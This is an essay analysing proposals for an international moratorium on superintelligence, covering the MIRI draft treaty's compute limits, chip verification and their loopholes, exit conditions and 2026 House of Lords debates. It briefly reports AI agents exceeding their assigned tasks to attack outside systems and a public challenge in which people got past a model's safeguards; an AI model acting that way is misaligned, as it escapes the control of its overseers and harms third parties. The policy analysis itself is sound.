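One objection to a pause is that AI might advance in a sudden jump when the pause ends, which would be harder to manage than steady progress. AI improves through more compute and better algorithms, and a halt on large training runs would not necessarily stop chipmakers or researchers. Companies could then use several years of accumulated improvements, known in the field as an overhang, all at once. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* set out this objection in 2023, in a summary of a debate among people who all thought AI dangerous. It explained that gradual progress lets developers find and fix faults in fairly simple systems before they build stronger ones.

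In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of the compute used for it. A company that paused for a year would restart with four times as much compute and could do research twice as fast. After a two-year pause, it would have sixteen times as much compute and could do research four times as fast. Better algorithms discovered in the meantime would speed up research further.

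The same growth offers a way to avoid the jump. Before the halt, Gan's company spends half its compute on research into stronger models. A year later, it could follow the old development schedule with an eighth of its compute, leaving the rest for safety research and customers. The jump would happen only if governments let companies use all their compute at once. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise envisions raising a compute cap in steps. He warns that a fixed end date would encourage developers to spend the last months preparing to accelerate.

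Better algorithms would keep improving AI even under a compute cap, so the 2025 draft treaty would also restrict some AI research. Its commentary expresses hope that the restriction would do almost no harm outside AI, but says it might have to be "somewhat broad within AI". The restriction would reduce the overhang but bar scientists from studying some topics.

It is uncertain whether a sudden gain in capability would be more dangerous than a gradual one. Gan assumes in his model that the risk of building stronger AI systems depends on how far capability rises, not how fast. The objection depends on society learning from each generation of AI in time to handle the next. If lessons from weaker systems do not carry over to superintelligence, gradual progress protects people less than the objection requires.

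Another opponent of a pause worries that progress would stall afterward rather than jump. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on a flood of investment, which a pause would end and which might be very hard to restart. A critic can fear either outcome, but a lasting loss of investment would make a jump less likely, because companies would have less money to exploit an overhang.

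### Surveillance and the risk of war

The argument from enforcement starts with the ban supporters' own claim that a halt must be global, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. A global halt needs inspectors who can find hidden projects and an authority that can stop them. Bostrom fears that such an apparatus might push the world towards totalitarian government. States might also accuse one another of cheating, rightly or wrongly, and go to war over it.

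Inspecting data centres is much less intrusive than watching citizens. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of checks under Plan A at 0.1 to 1 per cent of the price of each new data centre, and data centres are easier to find than people with laptops. This argument weakens with time because, as algorithms improve, a dangerous system may need less hardware, and inspectors would have to check ever smaller computers. In Bostrom's extreme case, a pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer machines, and no government could then control it.

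Even without a treaty, a state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead has a reason to attack first, so a moratorium should not be blamed for all of the risk of war. Much would depend on whether the moratorium exempts military work. Bostrom warns that a national halt with an exemption for security work would move AI into secret military projects, but he accepts that a verified international ban on all new frontier systems might avoid this.

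### Entrenched leaders and a halt without end

Smaller companies fear that a freeze would protect today's leaders. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He told WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that if everybody stopped, the owner of the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objected in particular to a "privately coordinated slowdown". In September 2026, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down.

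These complaints are strongest against an arrangement that the leading companies make among themselves. A public limit could instead increase competition. If governments capped training at the level of today's best models, the leaders would have to stop and Bellamy's institute could spend six months catching up. The leaders would still keep their customers, money and chips, though, and regulators would have to watch more companies at the frontier.

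A halt might also outlast its purpose. Bostrom compares restarting development to getting into cold water, which a swimmer intends to do but keeps putting off. The people in charge would usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they could wait, and their successors might reason the same way. Under a tightly enforced global ban, development could not continue anywhere. Never building superintelligence would, in wolajacy's view, be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

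The agreement could set out in advance how the pause would end. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation set up at the start would specify the conditions for resuming safely. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with about four months' notice. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he examined contains criteria for ending the treaty once it has served its purpose. AI companies would also try hard to meet whatever test the organisation set, whether or not the danger had passed, and opponents of AI would try to keep the ban in place.

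### Doubts about the danger

Sceptics of superintelligence see no justification for a halt. They argue that nobody has built such a system, that the case for fearing it relies on analogy and theory, and that a halt would have definite drawbacks. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) complains that people use "artificial general intelligence" for anything from an all-knowing machine to a chatbot that rarely makes things up. It also argues that the warnings backfired by convincing people that superintelligence was possible and powerful, which inspired the founding of OpenAI and its rivals. The researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell criticised the 2023 letter for neglecting the misuse of existing AI in favour of hypothetical threats, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* recalls.

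The danger from AI is uncertain but could still be large. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and one Plan A author puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if governments adopt the plan. These are personal judgements that nobody can check, but a sceptic's estimate near zero is also a judgement. In summer 2026, AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks and attacked outside computer systems. These incidents made loss of control look less hypothetical, although the agents were far from superintelligent.

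Doubts about superintelligence weaken the case for some proposals more than others. If superintelligence is impossible or very distant, a ban on superintelligence alone would do little harm, because nobody could break it. A compute cap would restrict ordinary AI whether or not the sceptics were right, so they have good reason to demand more evidence before accepting one.

### A two-year delay in numbers

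A simple sum shows how much the verdict depends on the assumptions. Every number here is illustrative. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive, that a catastrophe would kill all of them, and that everyone's life counts equally. Call the chance of catastrophe without a delay *p*, the share of that chance which a two-year delay removes *d*, and the number of lives lost for each year of waiting *c*. The delay saves more lives than it costs if

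8 billion × *p* × *d* > 2 × *c*

The highest plausible value of *c* is 62 million, the number of deaths in the world each year, which would be correct if superintelligence prevented all of them. The value would be 6 million if superintelligence prevented about a tenth of the deaths that existing AI and ordinary medicine would not.

| Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Share removed by delay (*d*) | Lives lost per year of delay (*c*) | Expected lives saved | Lives lost over two years | Better choice |
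|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 62 million | 160 million | 124 million | Delay |
| 2% | 20% | 62 million | 32 million | 124 million | Go ahead |
| 10% | 5% | 62 million | 40 million | 124 million | Go ahead |
| 50% | 5% | 62 million | 200 million | 124 million | Delay |
| 2% | 20% | 6 million | 32 million | 12 million | Delay |

At the highest estimate of the loss from delay, waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe (*p* × *d*) by more than about 1.6 percentage points. Somebody who puts the risk at 10 per cent would need to believe that two years of work could remove about a sixth of it. At the lower estimate, removing a sixtieth would be enough. The calculation is biased slightly towards going ahead, because it counts the loss from delay in full even though the benefits would never arrive if the launch ended in catastrophe. It also leaves out war, cheating and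 the possibility that a pause never ends, which biases it towards delay.

The formula cannot settle whether to pause, because it leaves out what authoritarian states might do during a halt. Amodei opposes a halt largely for that reason. He does want a slower pace, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which implies a large *d* and a strong case for delay.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

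Evidence could narrow several of these disputes, and people with the same values who disagree about a pause today could agree once they had it. The value of *d* depends on how hard safety is, and researchers could learn more about that by measuring whether their methods still work as models improve. The speed of AI progress determines how soon a halt would have to begin and how large an overhang would build up. Evidence could also show how well inspectors find hidden data centres and how many deaths better AI would prevent.

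They could also agree on every fact and still disagree, most obviously about whether to count future people. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that 80 billion more people would live later if humanity survived. In the table's second row, the expected lives saved by the delay would rise from 32 million to 352 million, which is more than the 124 million deaths it would still cause. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. But counting future generations also increases the harm from any other catastrophe that strikes during the delay, and from a ban that becomes permanent.

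Economists have studied how much risk is worth taking for a richer and longer life. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors should accept more risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs extinction against faster growth in consumption and concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety, even on conservative assumptions. That conclusion supports more safety research with or without a pause.

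People also weigh liberty differently. Those who highly value freedom of research, or who fear any global authority, may reject a ban that would save lives on average, while others may think a few companies violate freedom more by risking everyone's lives. Haggstrom thinks requiring consent from everyone on Earth would amount to a permanent ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. A moratorium would need consent too, because people who are already old or ill would bear much of the burden and have the least time to wait.

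## How a halt would be written and checked: the treaty drafts of 2025 and 2026

The most detailed draft treaty for a global halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published it in November 2025 to show how governments could write the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence into law. Its fifteen articles cover training, chips, research, inspection and the use of force. MIRI's researchers call their numbers guesses and accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty. Other papers from 2024 and 2026 examine how governments could check compliance with such an agreement and when it should end.

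### Limits on training

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so governments would instead limit training compute and presume that anyone who exceeded the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. Developers would need permission to train with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

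These limits are low. The ban on new models would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones on the same scale. MIRI favors a low limit because it is hard to predict when a model will become dangerous and because models of any given size improve every year.

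To get permission for a medium-sized run, a developer would have to submit all its training code and give supervised access to its data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list. Officials could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, in some cases even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

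An executive council, made up at first of the United States and China, would run the agreement and could act only if both agreed. A technical body under it would employ the specialists and keep the list of approved methods. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Because this structure gives international officials little power, a US administration that rejects global governance of AI might find it easier to accept.

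### Registering the chips

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the chips are. The draft would require any group of linked or neighbouring AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Each government would register these clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

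Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they were, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could cap yearly production so that no country could stockpile chips for a breakout.

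The 120-day deadline contradicts the draft's appendix. There, MIRI expects authorities to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, but allows two years for the smallest. The appendix is more realistic, since MIRI thinks clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

### What an unregistered cluster could do

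The largest cluster that an owner could keep without registering it is 16 H100s. One H100 can perform 989 trillion FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers, which developers can also use for training. MIRI assumes 8-bit numbers and chips that work at half their top speed, which it considers realistic but optimistic. The cluster's speed is then

16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

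Dividing the size of a training run by this speed gives the time it would take:

- 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins: 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10²³ FLOP, the limit on further training of an existing model: 73 days
- 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for a new model: 731 days, or two years

With 16-bit numbers, each of these times would double.

Two years is long enough to discourage most people from training an illegal new model this way. The limit on further training of existing models offers much less protection. Someone with $500,000 worth of chips could download a powerful, openly released model and train it past the legal limit in about ten weeks, without owning anything that the authorities had to know about.

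The same sum shows how quickly larger clusters could break the rules before anyone registered them.

| Cluster (H100s) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registration deadline in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | None (2 years for anything larger) |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
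| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |

For clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips, the registration deadline falls just before an illegal run that started on the first day could finish. But a cluster slightly below one of these sizes gets the next deadline. The owner of 900 H100s could train a banned model in 13 days but would not have to register them until day 100. The first months of a halt would therefore be risky unless governments had located most of the chips beforehand, as MIRI recommends.

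Smuggled chips make a halt harder to check. If 1 per cent of the smuggled chips that Epoch AI estimates are in China (about 6,600 H100-equivalents) stayed hidden and were used together, they could complete a banned training run in less than two days.

### Ways of checking

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys methods governments could use to check on one another. It assumes that a cheating state would be willing to spend billions of dollars to evade the rules, so a method that would catch an ordinary company might not be good enough.

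Physical inspection is possible now. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips, seal them and install cameras to make sure nobody removed them. Scher and Thiergart estimated that governments could set up a register of chip owners in less than a year. As of November 2024, they knew of nobody centrally tracking the millions of existing AI chips. New chips would be easier to track, because fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced ones.

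Satellites and electricity records can reveal large sites that a government has not declared. A hundred thousand H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling, which requires substations and power lines and produces a lot of waste heat. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart were more doubtful. They thought this kind of detection might work above 50,000 chips, but they preferred to track the chips themselves because a state could hide them among other computers. Neither estimate covers the smallest clusters, such as sixteen H100s, which use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

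After finding the chips, inspectors would still need to know what the chips were being used for. Owners could log every job, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check that the results matched. To protect commercial and military secrets, the reruns would have to take place in a data centre that both governments trusted, and none exists. Inspectors could also guess the type of job from a chip's power use, but a determined state might disguise the job.

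A simpler method is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. With current techniques, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that run a finished model for users. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones to the outside. The group could still run existing models but could not usefully join a large training run. According to Scher and Thiergart, this would need only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code.

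Mechanisms built into the chips could eventually replace many visits. A chip could prove roughly where it was by replying to servers in known places, since the delay limits how far the signal can have travelled. It would sign each reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could resist a skilled state. In 2024 they expected a secure new design to take at least two years, and the new chips to need more than another year to make up most of the world's supply. Alternatively, a sealed device could be fitted beside an existing chip and destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They estimated that this device would take one to two years to develop and another year to make and install. In 2025, MIRI's researchers knew of no significant progress on secure chips.

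Interviews and whistleblower reports can be used now and could expose projects that leave little physical trace. The draft agreement would forbid reprisals against whistleblowers, offer them and their families asylum, and cancel confidentiality contracts that prevent staff from reporting violations. These protections would be least useful to scientists in a secret military programme, who might be unable to leave the country.

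Most of the methods in the 2024 survey needed years of development. Scher and Thiergart still concluded that governments could probably verify many agreements at short notice, because inspectors with enough access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

### Why a compute cap leaks

Better algorithms would weaken a compute cap. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, 10²² FLOP would achieve in a little over four years what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today. The unregistered cluster of 16 H100s, which now needs two years to train a 10²⁴ FLOP model, could then train an equally capable one in a week. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

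Developers could also spread one training run over many sites. Ten unregistered clusters in different buildings would cost about $5 million and could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days, or somewhat longer if the connections between them were slow. The draft would make this illegal by treating all chips that work on one job as a single cluster. But each site would look legal by itself, and inspectors would have no reason to visit it without a tip-off.

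Existing models are another gap. Many developers have released theirs openly, and no government can recall the copies. MIRI's limit on further training would prevent large changes to these models but not better ways of using them, such as improved instructions.

If an existing model could do AI research by itself, inspectors would also have to check what people were using it for. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers thought models were not obviously capable enough to make this necessary, and they did not know how hard the monitoring would be. AI companies have since automated part of their research, so a treaty signed now would probably need this monitoring from the start.

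### Banning some research

The draft would restrict research on new ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of training AI outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. The technical body would classify each topic as banned or monitored. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

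Officials would have fairly few people to monitor. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways of enforcing such a ban. AI software could screen known AI companies' code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Governments could look for secret projects by paying informants, running sting operations and searching premises with a warrant from an international judge. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for paying informants. It gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

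One of his most useful proposals is for inspectors to look for unfamiliar methods in the code of every training run on a large registered cluster. A secret team might invent a better method on a few chips, but it would usually need a large cluster to get the full benefit. If the team used a registered one, inspectors could notice the method and investigate where it came from.

Scher concedes that small-scale research is almost impossible to detect. About half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100s provide, which is half of what the draft would let an owner keep unregistered. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers trying to advance frontier AI would eventually need more chips, which would make them easier to discover.

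The threat of prison would also deter most people. Scher guesses informally that a ban would cut total effort in frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, an unregistered cluster that could have caught up in four years would need about forty, even at 10 per cent. That calculation is optimistic, because AI systems could take over the work of the researchers who left. A secret project would then need only chips, a copy of a capable model and a few staff, so fewer people could inform on it. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

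He also warns that governments could misuse these powers to suppress political opponents or legitimate science. He does not settle which research to ban, and inspectors could not enforce a ban until someone did.

A ban on publishing research would face a constitutional challenge in the United States. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works outside government. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether this secrecy rule violates the right to free speech.

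### Outsiders, cheats and countries that leave

Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. They could still remotely rent monitored chips in member countries, unless members decided to stop that too. Members could buy chips freely under supervision, which would give other governments a reason to join. Inspectors would need to monitor Taiwan's chip factories, but Taiwan could probably not sign as a state. MIRI suggests that Taiwan accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

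Countries that stayed out could still face enforcement. Given credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. MIRI bases this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many lawyers dispute that the right covers a danger that has not yet materialised.

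The draft is weakest when the suspected violator is the United States or China. Members could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no right to refuse such an inspection, although Scher notes that nobody has ever requested one.

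A government whose request was blocked would have to rely on its own intelligence. It could impose sanctions or attack the site without the council's approval. A threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, so in practice the two governments could probably only impose sanctions or leave the treaty.

A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines under supervision. Small countries might comply under pressure, but it is difficult to see who would make the United States or China comply. MIRI mentions a stronger safeguard, a switch that would let each of those two governments permanently shut down the other's clusters, but left it out of the draft.

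### Introducing the agreement in stages

MIRI's researchers did not expect governments to sign the whole text at once, so they outlined a sequence that starts with small steps. The American and Chinese leaders would begin by declaring that they would not be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Their officials would then set up secure communication lines, exchange confidential lists of their most powerful systems and data centres every year, and announce large training runs in advance. The two countries would negotiate limits and test inspection methods only after that.

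The early steps would not slow AI development, so a government that opposed a halt could still take them. They would also provide some of the information a later halt would need, such as where the large data centres are. But they take time, during which companies would train stronger models and install more chips that inspectors would later have to find.

### When the halt would end, and who would decide

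The draft has no end date. Its commentary suggests conditions for lifting the limits, including several years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a single AI project under international supervision. Since the council can raise the limits only by consensus, either the United States or China could keep them in place indefinitely.

Finke's plan would halt development for a fixed period of five years. Its new organisation would propose conditions for resuming, which would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society, and the member governments would have to accept them. If the governments could not agree by the end of the period, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. A government that wanted to resume could therefore reject every proposal and wait. Disagreement could thus end the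 halt, whereas under MIRI's draft disagreement between the two governments would prolong it. This difference would probably matter more to negotiators than any list of conditions.

Finke compares seven types of exit condition. A fixed date is easy to check and common in treaties, but it is unrelated to the danger. Governments could instead wait for a period without AI accidents, but a good record with today's models would be weak evidence that stronger ones are safe, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident. If the halt could end only after countries created a joint global project, any country whose participation was essential could keep the halt in place.

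Progress in safety is the only condition that Finke rates as highly accurate, but nobody has a reliable measure of it. He describes developers who rewarded testers for getting past a model's safeguards. After about 3,000 hours of attempts, no tester had made the model give harmful answers in all ten test cases. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had used the first trial as its exit test, the halt would have ended too early.

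Governments could ask a council of experts to decide, but its members might weigh unemployment against the risk of extinction differently from the governments. Finke thinks countries would be less willing to join if outsiders made the final decision, so his organisation can only make proposals.

His notice period for leaving is a third of MIRI's because a company has built a frontier data centre in about four months. If a country outside the agreement suddenly started to catch up, members could leave and respond before it overtook them. MIRI assumes that members would stop such a country, by force if necessary, so its draft has less need for a quick exit.

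### Technical and political obstacles

The obstacles to capping the largest training runs for a few years are mainly political. Inspectors could start with cameras, seals, slow network cables and visits to data centres that intelligence agencies already know about. But the United States and China would each have to admit the other's inspectors to its data centres and let the other veto its training runs. MIRI acknowledges that the United States would also give up its lead in AI.

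A halt lasting decades would face technical obstacles even if both governments were sincere. They could not find every small cluster, and the ones they missed would become more dangerous as methods improved. They also have no precise definition of the research they would need to ban and no test for when it is safe to resume.

If a chip could prove remotely that it was not training a banned model, some of the political concessions would be smaller, because each country could admit fewer foreign inspectors. The United States could fund the engineering now without agreeing to any limit. However, if the 2024 estimates still hold and engineers started in December 2026, the sealed devices would be in place between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. A halt agreed during the current presidential term would therefore depend mostly on human inspectors.

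## January to June 2026: why UK parliamentarians judged a moratorium desirable but out of reach

The House of Lords, the UK's unelected upper chamber, discussed superintelligence four times between 8 January and 3 February 2026. On 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister, asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligence. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, replied that a moratorium would be "highly desirable" but not possible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI development while Donald Trump was president.

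Ten peers spoke before the minister answered, and six of them favoured a moratorium, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes the official record. Only Neville-Jones said that she wanted one but that it was out of reach for now. Peers chose whether to take part, and ControlAI had supported at least two of them, so their views are a poor guide to opinion in Parliament. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, out of roughly 1,500 in the two houses.

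### Lord Hunt's case for an agreement

Hunt argued that a halt would serve even the countries in the AI race. Military powers want AI that gives them an advantage, but if they build it into their weapons and infrastructure, they may lose control of both. He said no nation, including Trump's America and China, had an interest in that outcome. In February, as governments gathered for an AI summit in New Delhi, Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* called international agreement "not only possible but necessary".

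The danger he described is a better argument that a moratorium is necessary than that one is possible. Governments act on the risks they believe in, and a government that expects to keep control of its AI will mostly see the military advantage.

To show that agreement was possible, Hunt cited a nuclear treaty of the 1980s, probably the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 per cent of countries have ratified. Ronald Reagan signed the missile treaty after beginning his presidency with a military build-up, which supports Hunt's case because it shows that a president's early position is not always final. But the first Trump administration withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

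Clement-Jones also cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. He said every country had signed it within two years, but it reached universal membership only in 2009. The protocol also had strong American support from the start, which an AI moratorium lacks.

Hunt's article also mentioned Britain's part in the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but the treaty still did some good because many other countries made and laid mines. Very few other countries train frontier models, so an AI treaty without those three would achieve much less.

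Hunt's most unusual precedent was the 14-day limit on human embryo research, which Baroness Harding, a Conservative, had raised on 8 and 26 January. In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to examine the ethics of this research. Her committee proposed banning experiments on embryos after 14 days, at a time when scientists could keep one alive for only about two days. The rule has lasted 40 years, and Hunt said it helped to set a global standard.

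Britain adopted the Warnock limit on embryo research without a treaty or anyone else's permission, and before any scientist was close to breaching it. A ban on superintelligence would also come early if the technology is still some way off. But embryo researchers were not competing for military power, and a British limit on AI would bind almost none of the leading developers. Clement-Jones said that a Lords committee had recommended the Warnock approach for AI eight years earlier, and that no government had followed it.

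Hunt also wanted ministers to take Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at his word. Hassabis had said at Davos the week before that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Under that condition, someone else would have to do the hard part of getting the others to stop. Hunt saw no sign that the companies could or would arrange this, so he turned to governments.

### Baroness Neville-Jones's argument

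Neville-Jones, a former security minister, agreed with Hunt about the danger and disagreed about Washington. Her argument runs as follows:

- People must keep control of AI, so a moratorium would be highly desirable.
- While Trump is in the White House, the United States will not regulate the development of AI.
- It will not help other countries to do so either, and will more probably stand in their way.
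- An international dialogue that starts from a moratorium is therefore unlikely to get going.
- Britain has to act by itself.

Her argument also depends on the unstated premise that a moratorium would fail without the United States. Few people would dispute that, given how much of the world's AI compute is there.

She offered no evidence about American policy in her short speech, but events in 2025 supported her. The Trump administration had refused to sign even the non-binding Paris statement and had rejected global governance of AI at the UN. Trump has continued to dismiss international guardrails since she spoke, as the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) noted at the end of November.

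Instead of a moratorium, she wanted Britain to hold a public consultation led by the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Under her proposal, AI researchers would have to tell the government what they were working on and how far they had got, but would not have to publish it. Companies that use AI would report what they use it for and submit to audits. She doubted they would do this well unprompted, because British companies had been slow to understand and reduce the dangers of poor cyber security.

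None of this would halt AI development. Ministers would learn from researchers' reports about the work Google DeepMind does in London, but not about most frontier development, which happens in the United States. She also recommended the two institutes partly because she saw them as separate from government, although AISI belongs to a government department. Her plan is best understood as preparation for treaty talks, since a country with a working system of disclosure and audit would have something to offer when they began. The system would be useful even if talks never began.

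### Unlikely, unenforceable or unwise

The other eight speakers differed on whether a moratorium was a good idea and on whether it could work.

| Peer | Is a moratorium desirable? | Could it work? | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Strasburger (Liberal Democrat) | Yes, "our only hope" | Hard to agree and harder to enforce | A moratorium with binding international rules |
| Bishop of Hereford | Yes, the only safe way forward | Did not discuss | The government should pursue a moratorium |
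| Baroness Foster (non-affiliated) | Yes | Yes, with verifiable commitments from the main AI countries | British leadership, with the Commonwealth as a place to start |
| Lord Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat) | Yes | Yes, because the threat is universal | Binding regulation of developers |
| Lord Tarassenko (crossbench) | Did not say | No, it would be unenforceable | An ethics commission, and a consultation on compulsory safety testing |
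| Lord Patel (crossbench) | Did not say | No | British rules, and co-operation with countries that already regulate AI |
| Lord Stevenson (Labour) | No, governments should not suppress discovery | Little chance of international agreement on regulation | A stronger British regulatory structure |
| Lord Markham (Conservative) | Not if it is one-sided | Only if everyone follows it | Heavy spending on testing and on "kill switches" to share with the world |

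Tarassenko said he had concluded that a moratorium was "unenforceable" after talking to colleagues at AISI and the Turing Institute, but he did not give his reasons. The treaty drafts support his view of a ban lasting decades, but "unenforceable" is too strong for a temporary cap, lasting a few years, on the largest training runs.

Markham explained his view by comparing superintelligent AI with nuclear weapons. North Korea built nuclear weapons, he said, even though they need enriched uranium and huge facilities that other countries can observe. He thought superintelligent AI would need far fewer resources, so a rogue state or even al-Qaeda could develop it undetected. He also thought the first to build it would probably win everything, so he feared their success more than he feared Western development.

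The comparison does not fit present technology, since frontier training also needs large facilities that other countries can detect. Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, had made the opposite argument on 8 January, when he described the scarce machines that make advanced chips as a choke point that governments could use to monitor and control AI, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. Markham's fear would become more realistic if better algorithms let a small group build superintelligence with little hardware. Even then, his objection would apply to a one-sided moratorium, whereas Hunt had asked for an international one.

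These peers would need different things to change their minds. A change in US policy would meet Neville-Jones's objection but not Tarassenko's, since he doubts that anyone could enforce a halt even if every government signed. Better inspection might persuade him. Markham would also want assurance that no rogue state could cheat. Stevenson thinks inquiry is part of human nature and that nobody should suppress the AI revolution, so neither US support nor perfect inspection would persuade him.

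### The government's preference for leading in AI

Baroness Lloyd, the technology minister who replied on 29 January, did not say whether the government would support a moratorium if others did, and she did not blame the United States. She said that existing regulators would deal with most AI at the point of use, when a bank or hospital applies it, rather than when a company trains it. She also said that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that a fund it supports would spend £15 million on alignment research. The institute was also co-ordinating a network of ten members, including the United States and the EU, that works on how to evaluate AI.

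She ended by saying that the government's ambition for Britain to be a global leader in developing and deploying AI would "keep us safest of all". She argued that it matters who builds the models, data and infrastructure, and that a competitive country has more influence over them. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, read her answer as dismissing Hunt's call.

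British expertise gives the government some influence over AI companies. They let AISI test their models voluntarily, partly because its testers are good. But this does not give the government control of their products. If an American developer lost control of a superintelligent system, a strong British AI industry would not protect anyone in Britain. Lloyd's argument is a better answer to the danger of depending on foreign suppliers, which worried several peers on 8 January, than to the danger Hunt had asked about.

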